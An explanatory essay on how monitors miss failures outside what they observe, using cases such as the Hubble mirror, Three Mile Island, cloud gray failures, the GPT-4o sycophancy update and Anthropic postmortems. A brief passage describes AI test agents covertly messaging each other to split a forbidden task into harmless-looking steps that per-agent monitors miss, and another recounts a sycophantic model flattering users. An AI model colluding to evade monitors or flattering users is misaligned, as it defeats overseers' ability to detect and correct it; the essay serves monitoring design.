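# Detecting failures in dimensions that a monitor does not observe

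## What does it mean for a failure to lie outside what a monitor observes?

A monitor is any mechanism that uses observations of a system to determine whether it is working. Examples include smoke alarms, the pressure switch on a boiler, the test suite of a program, and the classifier that scans an AI agent's actions for signs of misuse. Each observes only part of what is happening. A smoke alarm reacts to particles in the air, so a house can fill with carbon monoxide without setting off an alarm that is working as designed.

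Process engineers, software testers and, more recently, people who evaluate AI models have each described this problem in their own vocabulary, but a few shared terms are enough to state it.

### State, observation and verdict

The state of a system is its full condition at a moment, including everything that nobody records. This is similar to the "total state" used in dependable computing, the field that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) includes computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition in the total state. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. This definition doesn't depend on what a monitor observes, so users can suffer an obvious failure for weeks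 while the monitor that should detect it receives nothing unusual.

A monitor works in two steps. An observation map, written φ, takes the state and passes on some of it: certain variables, perhaps certain combinations of them. A decision rule, written g, turns whatever arrives into "alarm" or "no alarm". Together:

M = g(φ(state))

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) uses this decomposition to study the runtime checks that AI agents write for their own programs. It replaces the momentary state used above with the whole execution history, so φ can include counts, rates and trends.

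The choice of φ limits which failures a monitor can detect, whatever g is. In *Requirements-based Monitors for Real-Time Systems*, Peters and Parnas (2002) consider a robot arm that traces a path through a paper maze with a pen. One possible monitor reads the commands that the control software sends to the arm. Another reads the position of the pen tip from a digitising tablet under the maze. If a joint slips, the commands are still correct, and only the tablet readings change.

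If a healthy state s₁ and a failing state s₂ satisfy φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then g(φ(s₁)) = g(φ(s₂)), so the two states get the same verdict. This holds for any g, including a fixed threshold, a neural network, or a panel of experts with ample time. If g is random, the two states get the same probability of an alarm. Records of past healthy runs can help g interpret φ's output, but they can't distinguish the two states because g has the same records in both cases.

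A monitor's blind set consists of the failing states that produce the same observations as some healthy state. Peters and Parnas arrive at the same set by asking, for each thing the robot might actually do, which other behaviours would look identical to the monitoring software. They describe two extreme ways to treat an ambiguous observation. An optimistic monitor accepts it if at least one acceptable behaviour could have produced it, so it misses exactly the failures in the blind set. A pessimistic monitor accepts it only if every behaviour that could have produced it is acceptable. This avoids the misses but raises a false alarm on every healthy state that shares its observations with a failing state. In the limiting case, the input devices deliver one constant value whatever happens, so the optimistic monitor accepts everything and the pessimistic one rejects everything. Peters and Parnas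 call a monitor with such inputs infeasible.

### A greenhouse with four devices

Suppose a greenhouse has a heater, a fan, a pump and a vent. Each either works or does not, and the greenhouse is healthy only if all four work. That makes 16 possible states, 1 healthy and 15 failing. The monitor has sensors on the heater and the fan, and it raises an alarm if either is broken.

It catches 12 of the 15 failing states. It misses the 3 in which heater and fan both work and something else does not. Here are the four states that send the monitor the message "heater works, fan works", with the effect of one more sensor, on the pump:

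| Pump | Vent | Verdict with two sensors | Verdict with a pump sensor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | no alarm (correct) | no alarm (correct) |
| broken | works | no alarm (missed) | alarm |
| broken | broken | no alarm (missed) | alarm |
| works | broken | no alarm (missed) | no alarm (missed) |

No decision rule using only the original two sensors can distinguish the 3 missed failures from a healthy greenhouse. The monitor can receive only four different messages, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Eight of them raise an alarm on "heater works, fan works", which catches all 3 failures but also raises an alarm every time the greenhouse is healthy. The other eight catch none of the 3.

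The pump sensor recovers 2 of the 3 at once. A second sensor on the heater would have recovered none, while a single meter showing whether the pump and vent were both running would have recovered all 3. The number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to what a monitor can detect, because an added sensor helps only if it gives different readings for states that φ previously merged.

The figure of 12 out of 15 also depends on treating all failing states as equally important. If devices break one at a time, only four failing states matter, and the monitor misses two of them.

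### Three ways to miss a failure

Not every missed failure belongs to the blind set, and "the monitor raised no alarm" covers at least three different situations.

Sometimes a monitor observes the relevant quantity but misses a failure because the reading falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Peters and Parnas imagine a tablet that locates the pen to within 2 mm. If the pen must stay at least 5 mm from any wall, an alarm set at 5 mm can miss a pen that is 4 mm away but reads as 6 mm. Raising the threshold to 7 mm catches every such case, but also sets off alarms for some pens that are really 8 mm away. Changing the threshold helps here because the reading, despite its error, still shifts when the pen drifts towards the wall.

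A failure is in an unobserved dimension when it depends on a variable that the monitor's readings don't reflect. For example, the same robot must stop when the operator presses a stop button, but the tablet records nothing about the button. If the arm keeps tracing a perfect path after the press, the tablet's readings are the same as in a good run in which nobody pressed the button. Wherever the alarm line is set, the monitor gives both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

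A monitor can also miss a failure because its check does not run, or because the check runs but its condition never occurs. Cao and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. An AI agent had written a program to play the game, along with a check that touching a diver adds one diver to the number on board. The researchers then changed the game so that nearby divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never touched a diver after that, so the check, though correct, gave no verdict in any of ten episodes. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without an alarm.

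From outside, a check that never applied looks the same as one that applied and passed. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives an example. Its monitors read the log of a running program and return "satisfied", "violated" or "?", where "?" means that the log so far does not settle the matter. In the test case, a simulated rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule requires that no cut shows up after the rover reaches a barrel, and another that gamma radiation never appears at a barrel. In the sample log, the rover passes two barrels without finding a cut, and no gamma radiation appears anywhere. The monitor returns "?" for both rules, even though it made two real comparisons for the cut rule and none for the radiation rule.

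A missing variable can also prevent a check from ever applying. Standard tools of this kind treat anything missing from the log as false, and Ferrando and Malvone object that something can be true without being observed. If the rover's radiation sensor failed, gamma radiation would no longer appear in the log, so the radiation rule's condition would always be treated as false and the rule would never apply again.

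One way to tell a badly placed threshold from a missing observation is to move the threshold. Cao and colleagues did this for 168 Seaquest failures of 20 programs. A check in their setup counts how often play confirms or contradicts it, and the standard rule raises an alarm when there are at least three contradictions and they outnumber the confirmations. That rule missed 52% of the failures and raised alarms in 21% of ordinary episodes. When the researchers varied the minimum count from 1 to 20, the share of failures missed ranged from 49% to 73%. When they dropped the comparison with confirmations and counted a single contradiction as an alarm, the rule missed only 11% of failures but raised alarms in 79% of ordinary episodes.

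The pattern has exceptions. In a second task, where programs add and remove servers to keep up with demand, a more sensitive threshold reduced the misses across four programs from 16 of 25 failures (64%) to 11 (44%) without any false alarms. Some real misses, though not all, can therefore be fixed by a better g.

### Structural and incidental blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, defines a measurement as blind to a class of failures if its value during such a failure cannot be told apart from the values of a working system, and no other signal in use flags the problem. As long as the set of measurements stays fixed, the expected time to detection is infinite. The failure is found when someone adds a monitor, the damage produces a signal elsewhere, or a person looks at the outputs directly.

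Bajaj calls a monitor's blindness to a failure incidental if some function of the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has deployed it. Her example is a simple pattern filter for personal data in a chatbot's output that the operator could have switched on but didn't. She calls the blindness structural if no such function exists.

Incidental blindness can be fixed by deploying the check, which may take an afternoon, but structural blindness requires a new kind of measurement. For example, when automatic scores have stopped tracking quality, developers can ask people which outputs they prefer. Further analysis of the existing signals would not help in that case, as the one-line proof shows.

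In the notation above, let φ* stand for what the monitor would observe if it used every available signal. A failure is structurally invisible if it matches some healthy state even under φ*. It is incidentally invisible if it matches a healthy state under the deployed φ but matches none under φ*. If the greenhouse pump already writes its status to a log file that nobody reads, a broken pump is incidentally invisible. If no instrument measures the vent, a broken vent on its own is structurally invisible until someone installs an instrument that does.

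Whether blindness is structural or incidental depends on which signals one counts as available, as Bajaj's main example shows. A widely used open-source library for training language models had a bug that replaced a correction factor for each token (roughly, each word fragment) with an average over the whole sequence. Loss and reward curves looked normal throughout. She classifies this as structural because only a comparison with an outside specification could have exposed it. But she also lists an audit of the per-token factors as a way to detect the bug, and those factors can be computed from quantities the training run already has, which would make the blindness incidental. It seems safer to treat "structural" as a claim about a stated list of signals.

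### When the missing dimension is a relation

An unobserved dimension can be a variable without a sensor, but it can also be a relation between variables that all have sensors. In that case, a failure can go unnoticed even though the log contains every variable involved.

Statistical process control, the branch of statistics that watches production lines for drift, has long treated a change in the relation between variables as a failure. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts for Measurement and Attribute Data* counts a process as out of control if a single correlation changes, even when every average stays the same. JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, a teaching page from a statistics software maker, gives an example of 100 readings of two variables whose correlation is about 0.8. One reading looks ordinary on separate charts of each variable but is plainly odd when the two are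 plotted against each other.

If both variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages, with the usual alarm limits at plus and minus 3, the readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are within limits on each variable's chart. A joint test computes (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, and compares the result with about 9.2, which 99% of healthy pairs stay below. With ρ = 0.8, the reading (2, 2) gives 4.4, which is below that threshold, and (2, −2) gives 40, which is far above it.

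Even when a monitor with both charts receives both variables, whether φ loses information depends on what reaches the final decision. If each chart passes on only "within limits" or "outside limits", the two readings produce identical pairs of flags, and no rule for combining flags can separate them. The relation between the variables is lost earlier, when each chart reduces its variable to a flag without reference to the other.

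The Seaquest failure is similar, but it involves a slightly different kind of relation. Cao and colleagues use "relation" to mean any one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers on board changes within 500 steps of play. In the altered game, that rate left its normal range by step 1,500 of the first episode. The records had always included the number of divers, but no check computed how often it changed.

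Failures of this sort are incidental as long as the raw readings are kept together. If a plant keeps only daily averages of its temperature and pressure, later analysis cannot recover how the two varied together from moment to moment.

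## How have real systems reported health while they were failing?

Investigators and engineers have reconstructed several failures in enough detail to show which readings looked healthy, which variable those readings left out, and what other evidence existed at the time. In most cases, some available signal pointed to the failure, so it could have been detected. In a few, the people in charge saw the signal but didn't believe it.

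### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. The specification required 70% of a star's light to fall within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. The 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat towards its edge. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the flaw to an instrument that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, used to test the mirror while polishing it about nine years earlier.

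The instrument was a reflective null corrector, which uses two small mirrors and a lens as an optical template for the desired surface. Technicians reflect light off the large mirror and through the corrector. The resulting interference pattern has straight stripes where the mirror matches the template, so the technicians polish the areas where the stripes bend.

A lens in the corrector that Perkin-Elmer used to test the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror was 1.3 mm out of place, though the design tolerated an error of only 0.01 mm. The corrector therefore produced the wrong optical template, and technicians polished the mirror to fit it almost perfectly. The final test showed a mismatch with the template of less than 0.014 wavelengths of light, better than the contract required, but the mirror's actual error was about 0.4 wavelengths.

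The test measured only the difference between the mirror and its template, the corrector. If m is the mirror's error and t is the template's, the reading is m − t. A perfect mirror tested against a perfect template gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a mirror with an error of 0.4 tested against a template with the same error gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Reading the stripes more carefully could not have distinguished the two cases.

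NASA's investigators could only partly reconstruct how the lens came to be misplaced, because the records were missing. To position it, technicians reflected light off the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole covered the end of the rod, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away. The light most likely bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The lens then couldn't reach the position based on the faulty measurement, so someone inserted spacers to make room, which might itself have been a warning.

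Two other instruments also showed the error. One was an inverse null corrector, a device that imitates the reflection from a perfect mirror, which technicians used to check the alignment of the main corrector. It should have produced straight stripes but never did, and Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the device. The other was an older corrector made only of lenses, which the staff used in May 1981 to measure the curvature of the finished mirror. They dismissed its result as less precise than the main instrument's. The board's chairman, Lew Allen, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that senior personnel had attributed the data to faulty test equipment.

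Perkin-Elmer believed that only the reflective corrector could measure to 0.01 wavelengths, so it gave little weight to less precise instruments. But an instrument too coarse to certify a fine tolerance can still detect a large error. NASA later found that the lens-only corrector was accurate to within 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse corrector to within 0.14, so both could reveal an error of 0.4. The same reasoning discouraged a test of the whole telescope. A test at full precision would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, and nobody ran a much cheaper, less precise test that would have caught a large error.

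Meanwhile, Kodak had made a backup mirror and tested it with two correctors of different designs. The investigators had strong reason to believe that the backup, which stayed on the ground, had the right shape.

Perkin-Elmer could not have detected the flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror with the reflective corrector alone, but its other measurements showed the flaw. Most of the test procedures didn't state what a correct result would look like, so inexperienced staff had no basis for rejecting a bent stripe in an interference pattern. Quality inspectors also had no access to the room where technicians assembled the corrector. Scientists discovered the error in 1990 when they analysed the telescope's first star images.

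### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

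The lamp depended on the command sent to the valve, not on the valve's position, so a valve that had stuck open gave the same reading as a closed one. The lamp was a response to this kind of failure; the President's Commission notes that the plant added it after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. It could reveal that the command to close had never been sent, but not that the valve had stuck afterwards.

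Several other readings indicated a leak. BTW Media, a technology news outlet, lists unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, water collecting in its sump, and falling coolant pressure. In testimony held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one witness recalled that people at the plant thought the valve was shut that morning, even though they suspected water had reached the sump.

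The operators made matters worse by relying on the gauge they trusted most. They had learned to watch the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that helps control its pressure. The level was high, so they feared the system was overfilling and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the supply alone.

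A rising level indicates too much water only if the pressure behaves as expected, so operators had to read the gauges for both together to recognise the problem. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the level rose while the pressure fell. The crew stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% power. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed this combination of readings more than a year before the accident. His analysis reached both the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator, but neither warned the companies running such plants.

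More instruments might not have helped. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators stopped the leak by shutting a second valve upstream of the stuck one, which took them about two hours and twenty-two minutes by BTW Media's account. In its investigation, the NRC had no direct record of the second valve's position and had to infer it from changes in building pressure and from temperature alarms on the stuck valve's outlet pipe.

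### Gray failure in cloud services

Companies that rent out computing power constantly check their many thousands of machines. They can fairly easily detect a machine that stops altogether, because it no longer answers. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) argue from their experience with production systems that major breakdowns tend to come from subtler faults, in which a component keeps running but runs badly. According to *Gray failure* (2017), a blog summary of their paper, the setting was Microsoft's Azure cloud, and examples of these faults include random packet loss, unreliable storage and severe slowdowns.

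Huang and colleagues identify "differential observability" as a key feature of such faults, meaning that a component's fault affects the programs that depend on it, but the failure detector may not detect it. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) illustrates this with an operator who runs health probes from inside the data centre. All the probes succeed, while users outside have spent the last hour trying to get requests through an overloaded firewall. The probes never cross the firewall, so changing their alarm threshold can't reveal the problem.

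Packet loss is different because it does affect the probe, but far too weakly. Suppose a network link drops 1% of packets at random, and a detector sends one packet every 10 seconds and raises an alarm after three losses in a row. Any given run of three fails with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so the first alarm takes about 117 days on average. A user's request that needs 100 packets has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of losing at least one, which the system must then resend, and the user notices within seconds. A better decision rule would work here, such as counting losses over a whole day instead of waiting for three in a row.

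Seven years after the first paper, Li and Huang (2024) still described the problem in almost the same terms in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk with new Azure case studies. Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what different components treat as a failure. In a separate talk, Huang presented Panorama, a tool that analyses a system's code and turns its ordinary components into observers of one another. Panorama uses evidence that the system already produces, since a program that depends on a faulty component is often the first to encounter the fault.

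AI agents that call other software can also appear healthy while they are failing. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system that substituted stored or default values when a service supplying user profiles began to time out. These values had the right format but lacked important fields, and later steps then wrongly approved some requests with full confidence. The logs recorded no failures, and engineers found the errors only when they compared the timing of the service's delays with changes in the decisions. Pandey doesn't name the company or say how many decisions were wrong.

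### A chatbot update that users liked

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of review.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users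 on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related behaviour, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. By this account, the gap in the evaluations was incidental.

People often approve of a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy can raise the A/B test score that is supposed to reveal a bad update. This is a more awkward defect than a missing variable because the score moves in the wrong direction. An alarm that triggers when approval falls will not go off, even with a more sensitive threshold. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

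Reviewing the changes individually also left a gap. The update combined several modifications that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model more sycophantic. If so, the individual tests could all have been accurate without revealing the combined effect.

One warning did come from the expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off. Their worry was more about tone and style, though, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

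After the release, OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good.

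### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model, not to a change in the model itself.

Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected.

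Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These checks did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

An average score can hide a failure that affects only a small share of requests. If a model normally scores 80% on a 1,000-question test sent through the live service, random variation alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those answers are wrong, the expected score falls by only 0.64 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 12.8 points, which would be easy to notice. But if the test runs on correctly configured servers that never receive misrouted requests, the score doesn't fall at all, however bad the bug becomes.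 Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it cites the routing error as an example of what this should catch.

The average also did not show that the poor responses were concentrated among a few users. Once a request went to the wrong server, that server was likely to handle the user's follow-up messages too. These users had consistently poor conversations while most had no trouble, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

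The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. The third affected how the model chooses its next word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and under certain conditions that method returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. In late August 2025 engineers removed the fix because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, and the fault began to affect answers. It was hard to study because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

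Users supplied the main evidence, but their early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. The reports did not become numerous and persistent enough to prompt an investigation until late August. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, also slowed the investigation. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug appeared, but the correction took another two weeks to reach every platform.

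### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) again describes three separate changes that together looked like a general decline. This time the underlying model service was unaffected. Each change got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the change had slightly lowered intelligence on most tasks and made delays much shorter. The monitor had therefore detected the loss, and Anthropic judged it acceptable. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

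The second change had a programming error. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that never leaves a session idle for an hour can't trigger this error, so its success is a vacuous pass, meaning that it found no problem because it never checked the relevant condition. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the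 public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.

A second symptom might have helped reveal the bug. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored work, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. But to anyone who didn't know about the bug, the forgetful answers and the usage complaints would have looked unrelated.

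The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer and the text between its actions to 25. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline on the chosen evaluations. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. This is the clearest example of incidental blindness among these cases, because an evaluation outside the original set could have measured the drop from the start.

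### Messages between test agents

A monitor that watches a group of AI agents may miss communication between them. Suppose a company tests many agents at once, each in a supposedly isolated environment, and monitors each agent's actions separately. If the agents find a way to exchange messages, they can divide a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. No single agent's record would then trigger an alarm, although a record of their messages could reveal the plan. The company has little reason to keep such a record if it assumes the isolation works.

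### How common are silent failures?

Bajaj, whose preprint distinguishes structural from incidental blindness, tried to measure how often monitoring misses failures. She assembled 50 incidents and classed an incident as "silent" if no monitoring alert fired and people learned of it through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. Of the 36 incidents with verifiable public sources, 19 (53%) were silent. The other 14 are composites she constructed from anonymised company experience, and she excludes them from her frequency claims.

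| Type of failure | Verifiable incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |
| Change in model behaviour | 4 | 2 |

Bajaj defines evaluation failures as failures of the measuring system and treats them as silent by definition, so the five cases in the evaluation row can't show how often failures are silent. Without them, 14 of 31 cases were silent, or 45%.

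Even the original figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68% if the 36 incidents were a random sample, which they are far from being. Bajaj drew them from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and press reports, which over-represent failures that caused serious harm. Failures that an alarm catches in ten minutes seldom lead to lawsuits, and failures that nobody has discovered can't appear in the collection. These two gaps bias the estimate in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is larger. The set is also mixed, and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and has nothing to do with language models.

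Bajaj assigned the labels herself. A second engineer, Pandey, independently classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with her on every one. Bajaj reports no such check of the labels "silent" and "not silent", on which the headline figure depends. She cites Pandey's own paper on production failures and discloses this connection.

The collection supports the modest claim that many serious, publicly documented failures of AI and related software came to light without an alarm. The contrast between types of failure is also plausible, although the numbers are tiny. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which fits the fact that standard monitoring measures crashes and delays.

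### What the cases have in common, and where they differ

| Case | What the trusted check measured | What it left out | Time until recognition or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | fit between mirror and test instrument | error in the instrument | about 9 years |
| Three Mile Island | command sent to the valve | position of the valve | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-4o update | test scores and user approval | sycophancy | about 3 days |
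| Claude routing bug | benchmark scores and trial releases | answers from the wrong servers | 30 days |
| Claude Code memory bug | code reviews and software tests | sessions resumed after an idle hour | 15 days |

In each row, the check measured something that normally goes together with good service, and the failure broke that connection. How quickly people recognized the fault seems to have depended less on its size than on how soon someone used the system for its real purpose. Perkin-Elmer's mirror had a large error, but nobody could photograph a star with it until it reached orbit, whereas a great many people were talking to GPT-4o within a day.

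The cases differ in where the information was lost. The valve lamp never received the valve's position, so the loss occurred in the observation map φ. Perkin-Elmer's staff received two correct warnings and rejected them, so the fault was in the decision rule g, which in this case was human judgment. Anthropic's reduction in reasoning fits neither description well, because the tests detected the drawback and the company disagreed with its users about whether it mattered. Extra sensors would have helped in the first case but probably not in the other two.

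Hindsight also biases these accounts, and NASA's investigators acknowledged that their judgments benefited from it. Once the cause is known, the bent stripes, the hot drain pipes and the testers' unease all stand out as warnings. At the time, they appeared among other odd readings that turned out to mean nothing, more than 100 simultaneous alarms, or the usual volume of daily complaints. None of the accounts includes how often similar discrepancies had proved harmless, so it's hard to judge how unreasonable it was to ignore these. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are also weaker because each company investigated itself, whereas the boards that examined Hubble and Three Mile Island included outside experts.

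## When is a failure provably invisible to a monitor?

Most of these failures left traces in existing signals. Others are structurally invisible, and researchers have worked out exactly when this happens for several kinds of system. Their results all depend on whether a failing state looks the same to the monitor as some healthy state, but they differ in what information the monitor has about the system and what counts as healthy.

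### Three meters on a junction

Suppose water enters a junction through pipe 1 and leaves through pipes 2 and 3. No water collects at the junction, so the flow in pipe 1 equals the sum of the other two. Each pipe has a meter, and a monitor combines the readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ into one number:

r = y₁ − y₂ − y₃

The residual r is zero when the readings are consistent. The survey *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) describes residuals as signals that respond to faults but not to control inputs or disturbances. For example, r stays at zero if someone opens a tap and all the flows change, but it changes if one meter develops a bias.

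| Condition of the meters | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Meter 1 reads 1 too high | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Meters 1 and 2 both read 1 too high | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Meter 2 reads 1 too high, meter 3 reads 1 too low | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Three correct meters would read 11, 7 and 4 if those were the real flows, so these readings give no grounds for an alarm. If the meters have errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the real flows cancel out of the residual and leave r = e₁ − e₂ − e₃. The residual is therefore zero exactly when e₁ = e₂ + e₃, so errors are invisible if they satisfy the same equation as the real flows.

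*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves, for every linear system, which sensor errors are invisible to a static monitor. A static monitor checks each set of readings without comparing it to readings from other times. The readings are y = Cx + e, where x is the system's state, the matrix C describes what the sensors measure, and e holds the sensor errors. The errors are invisible exactly when e = Cx′ for some possible state x′. The paper is mainly about deliberate attacks, but the same equations describe leaks, pump failures and broken sensors.

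The theorem also shows that the smallest number of faulty sensors that can escape notice is the smallest number of sensors that any state can move away from zero. Any flow through the junction uses at least two pipes, so a single faulty meter is always detectable, but two faulty meters can mask each other's errors. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) reports that errors in as few as four measurements can escape a static check in a standard power-grid test network with 14 connection points.

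A static monitor of this kind also misses every fault that changes the system but leaves the sensors working. If the pump that feeds the junction loses half its power, the flows drop to 5, 3 and 2, the meters measure them correctly, and r is still zero.

These results assume exact readings. Noise in real meters can also hide small biases. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that a fault that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it.

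### Where to put the next meter

A second meter on pipe 1, with reading y₄, gives a second residual, y₁ − y₄. If meters 1 and 2 both read 1 too high, this residual is 1 and exposes the fault. If meter 2 reads 1 too high and meter 3 reads 1 too low, both residuals are zero, because the two errors cancel in the first residual and neither meter on pipe 1 is wrong.

In the original junction, errors in any two of meters 1, 2 and 3 can offset each other and go undetected. A duplicate meter on one pipe exposes such errors in the two pairs that include that pipe, but not in the remaining pair. Duplicates on any two different pipes cover all three pairs. A fault then stays hidden only if at least three meters are wrong by matching amounts.

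Locating a fault takes more meters than detecting one. With the original three meters, r = 1 could mean that meter 1 reads high or that either of the others reads low. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that some fault in k places can't be located if and only if some combination of at most 2k faults is invisible. The original junction has invisible pairs, so an operator can't always locate even one faulty meter. With two duplicates, the smallest invisible combination has three faults, so each single fault produces a different pattern of residuals.

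When a larger system has hundreds of equations with uncertain coefficients, engineers often use structural analysis, which records only which unknowns appear in which equations. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) gives the usual criterion that a fault is structurally detectable if the equation it affects belongs to the overdetermined part of the model, which has more equations than unknowns. The junction has three unknown flows and four equations, one for each meter and one for the conservation of water, so there is a spare equation to check the flows against. Without meter 3, the monitor could still calculate all three flows, but it would have no equation left to check them.

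The same count shows whether the monitor can tell two faults apart. To check this for faults in meters 1 and 2, an engineer deletes meter 2's equation and counts the rest. Three equations remain for three unknowns, so there is no spare equation and the two faults look alike. Engineers also search for the smallest overdetermined groups of equations, because each group provides one test. With a duplicate on pipe 1, the two meters on that pipe form one group. Each of them also forms a group with meters 2 and 3 and the conservation law.

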